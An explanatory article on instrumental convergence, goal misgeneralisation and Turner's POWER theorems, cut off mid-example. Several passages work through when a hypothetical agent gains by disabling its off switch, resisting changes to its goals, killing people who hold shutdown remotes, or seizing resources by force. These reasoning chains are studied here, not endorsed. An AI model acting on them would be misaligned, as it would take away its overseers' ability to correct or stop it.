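# Instrumental convergence and goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning agents

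## Agents, rewards and goals

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims have reason to seek many of the same means, such as resources, open options and their own continued operation. Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of learning in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though they rewarded the right behaviour throughout training. In AI safety, the two ideas together form the classic case that goal-directed machines may be hard to align with their designers' intentions. Researchers have developed both ideas mainly for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward after each step, and changes in ways that bring in more reward.

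### A robot, a floor and a coin

A gridworld is a toy environment divided into squares, such as a ten-by-ten floor with a robot (the agent) and a coin (the goal). *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses a gridworld where the agent has four possible *actions* (up, down, left, right). The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the positions of the agent and the goal. On the ten-by-ten floor, each can be on any of 100 squares, so there are 10,000 states.

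A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. On a dry floor the action "up" always moves the robot one square up, but on a slippery floor it might fail one time in ten. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state. In this example the reward is 1 when the robot stands on the coin, which also ends the run (an *episode*), and 0 everywhere else. States, actions, transition function and reward function together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of the field. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The model also assumes that the robot sees the whole state. A more general version covers robots that see only the squares in front of them and so need some memory of where they have been.

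The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually written as a probability for each action in each state. To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole stretch of behaviour, and that score is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the *discount rate*. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, works an example that fits the robot well. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, and one that lies 17 steps away is worth 0.84. A detour of two squares therefore costs the robot 0.02. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and a robot standing more than a step from the coin has no reason to go anywhere. One can also read the discount rate as a life expectancy: it is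 as if each step carried a chance of 1 − γ that everything stops, so that an agent with γ = 0.99 expects to last about 100 steps. (How much the future counts will matter a good deal to arguments about whether an agent has reason to stay switched on.)

The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return. On the dry floor, any policy that always takes a shortest path to the coin is optimal. If the states are few enough to list, someone who knows the transition and reward functions can calculate an optimal policy exactly. A video game seen as raw pixels has too many states for that, and the agent usually has no access to the rules, so designers use a *learned policy*, which is whatever policy the training produces and may not be optimal.

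The reward function determines which actions are optimal in all 10,000 states, including those the robot never visits, but the robot learns its policy from limited experience. If the coin is always in the upper right corner during training, only 100 of the 10,000 states occur, one for each position of the robot. In those states, "go to the coin" and "go to the upper right corner" are both optimal and produce the same moves, so no amount of further training on them would favour the first rule over the second. If someone then moves the coin, the robot is in one of the other 9,900 states, and the two rules lead it to different squares.

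A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets later. The designers may cause one by moving the agent to a new environment. The agent can also cause one itself, for instance by using up a resource that was plentiful during training.

Much of the mathematics on instrumental convergence concerns optimal policies, whereas the experiments on goal misgeneralisation concern learned ones. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) explicitly use optimal policies as a formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents and leave extending their results to learned policies for later work.

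### How training shapes a policy

Langosco and colleagues trained their game-playing agents with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It trains two things side by side. The *actor* is the policy, a neural network that takes in the state, or a picture of it, and puts out a probability for each action. The *critic* is an estimate of value, which may share part of the same network. The actor plays for a while, and the algorithm then works out an *advantage* for each action: how much better things went than the critic had predicted. In its simplest form this is

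$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where V is the critic's estimate. If the critic already values each square by the shortest path from it, a step towards the coin scores 0 and a step away from it, 15 squares out, scores 0.84 − 0.86 = −0.02. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, moves the critic's estimates towards the returns that the actor obtained, and sends the actor out to play again.

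PPO also discourages large changes to the policy in each update. An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation, constrains how far the policy may move at each update, but it is relatively complicated to implement. PPO uses a simpler device. Once the probability of a good action has risen by a set proportion, typically 20 per cent, the algorithm stops rewarding further increases on the same batch of experience. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this device and −0.39 with no restraint on updates. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, the device does not rule out large changes to the policy or guarantee safety.

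The training procedure uses reward only as numbers attached to steps that the agent took, and it does not copy the reward function itself into the network. This matters more for understanding the agent's goals than any other feature of the procedure.

### Three things that go by the name of "goal"

"The goal" of a trained agent can mean any of three things: what the designers want, the reward function (a piece of code or a learned model of human ratings), or the goal that best describes what the agent does. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls these the programmers' intended goal, the *base objective* and the *behavioural objective*. In the gridworld, the designers want a robot that fetches coins, the reward function gives a reward of 1 for standing on a coin, and the robot, after its one-sided training,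 goes to the upper right corner.

A reward function can fail to capture what its designers intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball, with human judges supplying the reward. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it looked like a grasp, and the judges rewarded it. This is usually called specification gaming or reward hacking.

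In the gridworld the reward function is fine, and the trouble lies between it and the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues give a simple way to tell such cases apart: look at the score. The claw did the wrong thing and earned high reward. The corner-seeking robot does the wrong thing and, once the coin has moved, earns hardly any reward by the very function that trained it. A better reward function would have helped with the claw. It would do nothing for the robot, since "1 for standing on a coin" already expresses exactly what the designers want. (Langosco and colleagues call the reward function itself the "intended objective". That is harmless in their experiments, where the two agree, but it can confuse a reader who comes to them from Hubinger and colleagues.)

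Crediting a neural network with a goal may seem odd, and the worry has some force. Hubinger and colleagues concede that one can assign a behavioural objective to anything, even a bottle cap, which is perfectly successful at behaving like a bottle cap. That description predicts nothing, whereas "it goes to the upper right corner" predicts where the robot will head from squares and in mazes it has never seen. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses "goal" in this thin, predictive sense, and its definition does not require the network to represent the goal internally or desire to reach it. Hubinger and colleagues reserve a separate term, *mesa-objective*, for a goal that a network represents internally and uses to search among its options. Whether an agent has a mesa-objective depends on its inner workings and cannot be settled from its behaviour alone.

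### Final and instrumental goals

If a locked door separates the robot from the coin, and the key is in another corner, every optimal policy fetches the key first, even though the key earns no reward. This assumes that the discount rate is above 0 and that there is no other way to the coin. Fetching the coin is the robot's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Fetching the key is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues only because the key helps with something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a human example in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Hardly anyone feels a drive to file a tax return, but filing one keeps people out of trouble, which serves many of their other purposes.

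In the same paper, Bostrom states the *orthogonality thesis*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents ..." An extremely capable agent could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on one particular island, or working out the digits of pi. Similarly, a planning program's skill in the gridworld doesn't favour any destination, because the program finds the shortest way to one square just as well as to any of the other 99.

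Bostrom allows for exceptions to the thesis, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. A more serious objection is that enough intelligence would bring moral insight, which would change what the agent wants. Bostrom answers partly with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. But the thesis does not need this view, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs, or it might be superbly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. This argument relies heavily on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and the choice of means. Someone who thinks that reason includes more than this can accept the thesis and still deny that such an agent would be fully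 rational, but skill at choosing means is what matters for predicting what a machine will do.

The thesis concerns only which agents are possible. Bostrom notes that it does not make it easy to give a machine any goal one likes. It also does not specify which goals a particular training method tends to produce.

### Where the two arguments came from

The first argument is that even if final goals can vary so freely, we can predict some things about an agent without knowing its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, which went online in November 2007 and appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, opens with a robot that plays chess. Nobody gave the robot a wish to survive, but it can't play chess if someone switches it off, so staying on serves its goal.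 Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarks that a nine-year-old nephew followed this easily, while some lecture audiences objected furiously. The same reasoning applies to a robot with almost any other goal. Omohundro used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom, who credits Omohundro with the underlying idea, found the word too suggestive of human urges and in 2012 restated the claim as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which says that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because those goals would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

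The second argument concerns how an agent might acquire a wrong goal. Informal discussions of it go back at least to 2016. Hubinger and colleagues gave it a systematic form in June 2019, with an example much like the robot and the corner. An agent learns to find doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors or, just as skilfully, to the red objects. This was a thought experiment. Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations in trained agents, initially calling the problem "objective robustness failure". They took the present name, goal misgeneralisation, from Rohin Shah, whose paper with colleagues followed in 2022 with further examples and a broader definition.

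Both arguments grew up around agents that act rather than systems that learn from text, partly because means are useful only to something whose actions change what it can do next. A robot that picks up a key, for example, can then reach a part of the floor that was locked. A program learning to predict the next word of a fixed collection of documents has no such means available, because its predictions don't change which document comes next. Omohundro accordingly defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking actions in the world, and left open how anyone might build it.

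Reinforcement learning is useful for studying goal misgeneralisation because it lets researchers separate an agent's skill from its goal. Langosco and colleagues match an agent's capabilities roughly to its grasp of the transition function and its goal to the reward function, which are separate parts of the mathematical framework. Image classifiers offer no such separation, so when one mislabels a doctored photograph, it is hard to say whether it failed at its task or succeeded at a slightly different one. When a robot navigates an unfamiliar maze but stops at the wrong square, it is much clearer that it has the skill but is pursuing the wrong goal.

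The arguments extend beyond robots and games. Ngo and colleagues criticise most earlier writing for relying on abstract concepts from classical AI, and they rework the arguments to apply to models trained first on large amounts of data such as text and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation covers any learning system, and one of their examples is a language model that asks its user an unnecessary question before adding 6 and 2.

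## Why different goals call for the same means

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis claims that certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals, and predicts that many intelligent agents will pursue those means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes three later versions of the thesis that include only the claim about usefulness. The prediction doesn't follow from that claim without further argument. The claim about usefulness is easier to examine, because one can calculate usefulness in simple enough cases.

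### The coffee robot

The best-known example, which closely resembles Omohundro's chess robot, is computer scientist Stuart Russell's robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. Russell argues in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering a cup of coffee and 0 for failing. If it stays on, it succeeds with probability 0.9, but there is a 0.2 chance that someone switches it off first, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Now suppose the robot can disable the switch, which takes time and battery and lowers its score by 0.01. Its expected score is then 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89, which is higher than 0.72, so the optimal policy disables the switch.

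More generally, if the robot succeeds with probability *p* when it stays on, and someone switches it off beforehand with probability *q*, disabling the switch at cost *c* pays when

$$c < pq.$$

Here *pq* is 0.18, so any penalty above 0.18 reverses the result. With the penalty at 0.01, the robot should leave the switch alone if the risk is below about 1.1 per cent. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public argument from 2019 in which Russell gave a starker version, where the robot has a button that switches off the human. Pressing it carries no penalty, so even the smallest risk of interference makes pressing it optimal.

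Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that the robot's interest in self-preservation disappears once the coffee has arrived. He is correct about this goal. If people only ever switch the robot off after delivery, *q* is 0, and the robot scores 0.9 with the switch intact and 0.89 without it. But his reply depends on the goal having an end. A robot that earns 1 for a cup at every step, with the same 0.9 chance each time and a discount rate of 0.99, has an expected return of 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90 if it stays on. A 0.2 chance that someone switches it off for good before the first cup lowers that return by 18, a hundred times the loss in the one-cup case.

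LeCun's other main reply was that designers would have to be very foolish to leave safeguards out of the objective. In the coffee example, a penalty for touching the switch does work if it is large enough. A penalty of 0.2 would keep the robot with one cup to fetch from touching the switch, but not the robot with a cup to fetch at every step. Russell doubted that designers would reliably get such terms right, and pointed out that Facebook itself had dropped clicks as an objective after using it on a very large scale. The coffee example can't settle this disagreement because it is about engineers and institutions.

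Tony Zador, LeCun's co-author on the article that started the argument, objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. The calculation can include this risk. If people respond by stopping the robot some other way with probability *r*, disabling the switch scores 0.9(1 − *r*) − 0.01, which beats 0.72 only while *r* is below about 0.19. Russell answered, correctly, that the result holds for the problem as stated. Zador also made a fair point that real situations may not look much like that problem.

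### Staying in operation

Bostrom argues more generally that an agent whose goals extend some way into the future has reason to survive, because it can often help achieve them if it still exists later. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) extends the argument from off switches to damage in general. An agent would have reason to harden its body, store its data redundantly, guard against intruders and spread copies of itself across distant places, so that no single accident could destroy them all.

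Whether survival helps a robot achieve its goal depends on what would happen if it were switched off. Suppose a newer robot, with a 0.95 chance of success, takes over whenever someone switches off the old one. The chance that the coffee arrives is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91, slightly better than the 0.9 chance if the old robot could never be stopped. A robot whose goal is that coffee arrive should leave the switch alone, whereas one whose goal is to fetch the coffee *itself* should still disable the switch. Omohundro expects agents with many copies to protect themselves anyway, since each can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

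An agent may also have several final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can serve one of them without serving the set as a whole. In the original example, the robot gains 0.17 by disabling the switch. If it also cares about obeying its owner, and loses more than 0.17 by disobeying, it does better to leave the switch alone.

All of this assumes that the robot can predict what happens if it is switched off. Its model of the world has to include the switch, the fact that pressing it stops the robot, and the fact that a stopped robot delivers no coffee. If the model leaves out the switch, the robot still loses a fifth of its deliveries to it, but can't work out how to prevent this.

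### Keeping the same goal

Omohundro's chess robot would resist an engineer who tried to make it value checkers as well. Suppose it expects to play 1,000 more games of chess, but after the change it would play 500 games of each. The changed robot would be content with that. But the robot decides whether to allow the change while it still values only chess, so it would count the change as a loss of 500 chess games.

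Bostrom calls the instrumental goal of preserving one's final goals *goal-content integrity* and considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software that can copy itself or move to another machine may lose nothing when one copy stops, so long as something with the same final goals carries on. The argument applies only to final goals, since an agent will routinely drop an instrumental goal when it learns of a better way to achieve its final ones.

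There are several exceptions, in which changing a goal serves the goal the agent already has:

- An agent may gain by visibly taking on a new goal, such as keeping its promises, if others will then make deals with it. Omohundro has a less friendly example, which he credits to Carl Shulman: an agent adds a taste for costly revenge to its goals and lets its enemies know.
- If part of a goal takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision, the agent may delete that part.
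- Some goals are about the agent's own goals. One might want to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion.
- An agent may accept a partial change to avoid something worse. Omohundro suggests that a defeated military system would rather keep some of its original goals than be destroyed, and that a very poor system might take payment for promoting a marketer's products.

Southan, Ward and Semler raise a different kind of objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. On their view, instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time.

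This is a point about what rationality requires. The chess calculation still holds for any agent that treats a change of goal as one more action and scores the consequences by its present goal, but not every agent does this. If the engineer's change takes effect after the next game and the robot plans only one game ahead, the change affects no outcome the robot considers, so the robot has no reason to object.

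### Better thinking and better tools

Omohundro expects agents to improve themselves mainly because an agent uses resources to improve its algorithm once but benefits for the rest of its working life. Whether an upgrade is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how long the agent will keep working. Suppose an agent produces one unit per step, and an upgrade would put it out of action for 100 steps and then raise its output by 10 per cent. With *N* steps left, the upgrade increases total output if 1.1(*N* − 100) > *N*, so *N* must be more than 1,100. An agent with 500 steps left would produce more without the upgrade.

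Self-improvement also carries a risk for the agent, because a modification that subtly changed its goal could spoil everything it does afterwards, judged by its present standards. Omohundro therefore expects an agent to study its own workings and write its goal down explicitly before it changes anything. That takes more foresight than the coffee robot needed, because the agent must predict how a future version of itself will behave.

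Omohundro also expects such agents to remove inconsistencies in their preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles, wasting time and fuel, and never end up better off. Markets and evolution select only against weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting, but a machine examining its own design could look for all its weaknesses in advance, if the search does not take too many resources.

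Bostrom is more cautious about this. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies, or that refuses to bet, loses little by keeping them. The value of knowledge is limited too. In the standard model, free information never has negative value, but information that won't affect any decision has zero value, and real information takes time to get and space to store. An agent with a reliable expert to consult may need little knowledge of its own. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently and then digests part of its brain. By contrast, better thinking would be enormously valuable to an agent with a nearly unlimited goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human).

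Much the same applies to technology, by which Bostrom means more efficient ways of turning inputs into outputs that the agent values. Because this depends on the agent's own values, handloom weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose mechanised looms, even though the looms made weaving more efficient. Even an agent with no rivals might not develop a technology if it has no use for the results, if its final goal forbids the research, or if it discounts the future so steeply that the later benefits never justify the investment.

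### Resources

Matter, energy, space and time are useful for almost any physical project. Omohundro argues that an agent benefits from acquiring them early, since it then has longer to use them and others can't take them first. This gives the agent a reason to explore.

An agent with a modest goal may still keep seeking resources. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Suppose that it has made them and is 99 per cent sure that it counted correctly. Another check would make it 99.9 per cent sure, and one more 99.99 per cent. The gains shrink quickly, but an agent that maximises expected utility, loses nothing by checking and has nothing better to do will keep checking, and will keep gathering resources to check with. This result depends on the checks having no downside. If success is worth 1 and each check lowers utility by 0.001, the first extra check gains 0.009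 and is worth making, but the next gains only 0.0009 and is not.

Bostrom thinks an advanced agent could come to need very little effort to acquire resources from space, because one self-reproducing probe could start a process that settles much of the universe. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use those resources to build defences, or computers for planning how to use the planet better.

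The argument fails for some agents. An agent may lack the technology to turn raw materials into anything useful, or may arrive after its competitors have taken everything within reach. Bostrom concedes that the strategic situation among several powerful agents is not well understood and may seriously qualify the thesis. Some goals also give an agent reason not to acquire resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an agent that aims to use as few resources as possible.

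*Toy model*, a thought experiment about robots pushing boxes, shows how much an agent's surroundings can matter. One robot earns a reward for every box it pushes onto a marked square, another has the opposite goal, a third's goal is to have just one box there, and a fourth's is to keep two weaker agents safe. The weaker agents hold remote controls that can switch the robots off or change their goals.

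With only one robot present, there is little convergence. The robot that wants a single box on the square would attack the weaker agents only if it expected them to interfere, or if attacking carried no risk. But when all four robots share the floor and the weaker agents press buttons at random, the first three robots all have reason to kill both weaker agents and take the remotes. Even the protective robot has reason to kill one of them, so that it can use the remote to protect the other. These conclusions come from reasoning about what each robot would do, not from training any, but they suggest that convergence depends on what the world contains as well as on the goals.

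### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to test the hope that an agent that cares about only one part of the world would leave the other parts alone.

In this model, the universe consists of regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region, and that action determines the region's next state. Regions do not affect one another directly, but the agent divides a single pool of resources among them at each step. A region's share determines which actions the agent can take there; a rocket launch, for example, requires fuel. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones, and stopping never requires any.

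A *strategy* is a complete list of actions and allocations. It is *feasible* if the agent has the resources for every action at the moment it takes it. The agent scores the final state of the universe by adding up a separate utility for each region,

$$U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n),$$

and chooses a feasible strategy with the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region, call it *h*, if *U*ₕ is the same whatever state *h* ends up in.

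The model also has to include a way for the agent to gain resources from a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan within one region a *cheap lunch* if it never leaves the agent with fewer resources than it put in and at some point produces new ones. They have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it.

Let *u* be the most the agent can achieve outside *h* without drawing any resources from *h*. Suppose that a cheap lunch in *h* would supply the resources for a strategy elsewhere that is worth more than *u*, and that the two plans don't compete for the same resources. The theorem is that if the agent is indifferent to *h*, every optimal strategy includes an action in *h* that produces new resources.

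The proof relies on the agent's indifference to *h*, which means that whatever happens there adds the same constant to its total. A strategy that takes nothing from *h* therefore scores at most *u* plus that constant, and the strategy with the cheap lunch scores more. Indifference gives the agent no reason to harm or spare *h*, so the resources it can gain there decide its choice.

An agent that cares a little about the region may still take its resources. If the state of *h* can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the same conclusion holds whenever the strategy elsewhere is worth more than *u* + Δ. Suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 10 without the region's resources and 13 with them. It will take them if Δ is 2, but if Δ is 5, the theorem doesn't determine whether it will.

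Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently but yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it starts with no energy, the region it cares about contains four 0s, and a region it doesn't care about contains four bits of any kind. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn two of the 0s to flip the other two, and it ends with two 1s. If it burns all four bits in the second region, it can flip all four 0s and end with four 1s.

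Giving the agent some concern for the second region changes the outcome but doesn't preserve the region. The agent now sets bits there to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0. Either result would go against the wishes of anyone living there who preferred a different pattern of 0s and 1s.

### Conflict, trade and other omissions

In the model, an agent that can use two sources of energy takes both, even if one is much larger. The abundance of energy in space, often given as a reason why a powerful machine would have no need to bother us, would therefore not lead such an agent to leave Earth's energy behind. The exception is when collecting from the smaller source uses up more than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this exception would protect Earth, where each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about a hundred million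 joules in plants and other living matter.

However, the theorem predicts only that the agent would take an action that produces resources, not that it would seize them by force. Buying electricity from the inhabitants would qualify. Some critics of Omohundro have argued that trade and cooperation are themselves convergent instrumental goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this as long as trade is the easiest way to get resources from people, an assumption they consider reasonable only for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

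The model accounts for losses from a fight only implicitly, through its assumption that a cheap lunch exists. That assumption may fail in a region whose inhabitants can wreck the solar panels. Suppose that trade would bring the agent 30 units for certain, while an attack would bring 100 if it succeeded and lose 50 if it failed. Attacking is then better only if its chance of success is above about 53 per cent. The theorem doesn't give that probability, and whether attacking is better for any real agent would depend heavily on it.

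Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other simplifications. Their agent finds the best strategy however hard the search, so the theorem doesn't show when a limited agent would start to behave this way. The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, so representing self-preservation requires a special rule under which certain states of a region leave the agent with no effective actions. The model treats rival agents only as part of the environment and assumes the agent can predict their behaviour. Since only the final state counts, the agent is perfectly patient, and the time horizons that mattered so much to the coffee robot have no effect.

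The theorem also applies to one utility function at a time. It gives the conditions under which a particular agent would take a region's resources, but it does not show how many possible goals meet those conditions. It therefore leaves the phrase "a wide range of final goals" informal. Turner and colleagues set out to make the phrase precise with a measure they call POWER and a proof that permutes rewards.

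## The proof that most reward functions favour keeping options open

When the possible outcomes are few, one can simply count how many goals favour a given action. In the video game Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze and has to avoid ghosts. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reduce it to three endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can finish at a cherry or at an apple. Ignore the game's usual score and give the three endings utilities of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to do this:

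| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two of the six rows, and in the other four an agent that maximises utility goes right. Any three different numbers would give the same result, because it depends only on the right having two endings and the left having one.

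The same reasoning works with more endings. Suppose that shutdown is one end state, that the agent could instead reach any of *n* others, and that someone draws a reward for each end state independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, shutdown is best with probability

$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

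With ten other end states that is about 9 per cent, and with 999 it is one in a thousand. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that accompanied the main paper, applies this to a position in noughts and crosses. Five of the available moves end the game immediately, and a sixth continues it, with five possible final positions. If every final position is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, continuing is best half the time, and each of the other five moves is best a tenth of the time.

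These figures assume that rewards are random and that every end state is equally likely to get a high reward. Early versions of the theory needed this assumption too. Turner and colleagues removed it in the version they published at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. The definitions and theorems below come from that version.

### Measuring what an agent could do

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is a standard view in philosophy. Money gives people power in this sense because it helps with so many things, and tying someone up takes power away. In a Markov decision process, the optimal value *V*\* of a state measures how well an agent could do from there, given a particular reward function. Turner and colleagues average this over a distribution 𝒟 of reward functions and make two adjustments:

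$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front converts the discounted sum of future rewards into an average per step. Without it, the sum would usually grow without limit as the discount rate γ approaches 1.

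A dead end is a state that the agent can never leave. If its reward is *r*, the agent collects *r* at every step, so the state's optimal value is *r*/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first *r* leaves γ*r*/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives *r*. If 𝒟 draws each state's reward uniformly between 0 and 1, the average of *r* is 1/2, so the POWER of a dead end is 1/2 at every discount rate.

Now suppose the agent can either stay in its current state for good or move to one other state and stay there. It will choose whichever of the two has the higher reward, so its POWER is the expected maximum of two uniform draws. The chance that both draws fall below *x* is *x*², so the expected maximum is the integral of 1 − *x*² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. For *n* draws, the same calculation gives *n*/(*n* + 1). POWER therefore rises with the number of states the agent can choose to stay in, but each extra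 state adds less than the one before.

An option is worth less if it does not last. If the agent can visit the other state but must return immediately, it can collect that state's reward only every other step, even when that reward is the higher one. The POWER of the starting state is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is close to 2/3 for a very impatient agent and falls towards 7/12 as the agent approaches perfect patience.

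Turner and colleagues say that one action *seeks more POWER* than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. The definition only compares two actions, so an agent that gains POWER at one step may give it up at the next. The blog post gives the example of a clown who steals millions from gangsters and then burns the money. If an agent is patient, moves it can easily undo have little effect on its POWER. When two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when the discount rate γ is 0.99.

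*Empowerment*, an older measure from information theory, is also meant to capture how much control an agent has. In a simple deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a chosen number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even. POWER needs no such cut-off because the discount rate determines how much later steps count.

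High POWER and optimality often coincide, but they are different properties. In another example from the blog post, an agent can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. With uniform rewards, waiting leads to a state with more POWER than the candy does. The probability that waiting is optimal depends on the discount rate. At γ = 0, the agent compares only the candy with the reward for waiting, so the probability is 1/2. As γ approaches 1, only the final outcome matters, and two of the three outcomes require waiting, so the probability rises to 2/3. For γ between 0 and 1, it is 1/2 + γ/6.

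POWER also depends heavily on 𝒟. If 𝒟 contains only the reward function that gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. A sceptic could say that the argument assumes a convenient distribution. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves a related limit for finite decision trees with utilities for final outcomes, using a similar definition of power. In that setting, no convergent instrumental goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face.

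### Orbits, and what "most" means

Turner and colleagues answer the sceptic by comparing each reward function with its own rearrangements. A *permutation* of the states changes which states get which rewards, and the *orbit* of a reward function is the set of versions that permutations can produce. The six rows of the Pac-Man table are the orbit of the utilities 10, 5 and 0. A function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to all the others has as many members in its orbit as there are states, while one that gives every state the same reward is the only member of its orbit.

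Distributions over reward functions have orbits too, since one can apply the same permutation to every function in the distribution. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit again has one member. A single known reward function counts as a distribution that puts all its probability on that function, so the theorems also cover cases where we know exactly what the agent is maximising.

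The definition of "most" treats an orbit as a vote. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be two quantities to compare, such as the probabilities that going right and going left are optimal. Then *f*₁ ≥ *f*₂ *for most* distributions if, for every 𝒟,

$$\big|\{\mathcal{D}'\in\text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}): f_1(\mathcal{D}')>f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big|\;\ge\;\big|\{\mathcal{D}'\in\text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}): f_1(\mathcal{D}')<f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big|.$$

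This definition of "most" requires the inequality to hold in every orbit, whatever rewards one starts with, which makes it stronger than the everyday word. It is also weaker in one respect, because a tie is enough. If Pac-Man's three endings all have utility 5, the orbit contains only that one utility function, under which left and right are equally good, and the condition still holds.

### Swapping two rooms

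The proof pairs reward functions. For example, a robot in a hallway must take one of two one-way doors. The west door leads to a room with no exit. The east door leads to a room where the robot can stay for good or take another one-way door to a back room and stay there.

For each plan, one can add up the time that the robot spends in each place, discounting later steps just as the return discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9 the totals are:

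| Plan | Hallway | West room | East room | Back room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go west | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Go east and stay | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Go east, then on to the back room | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

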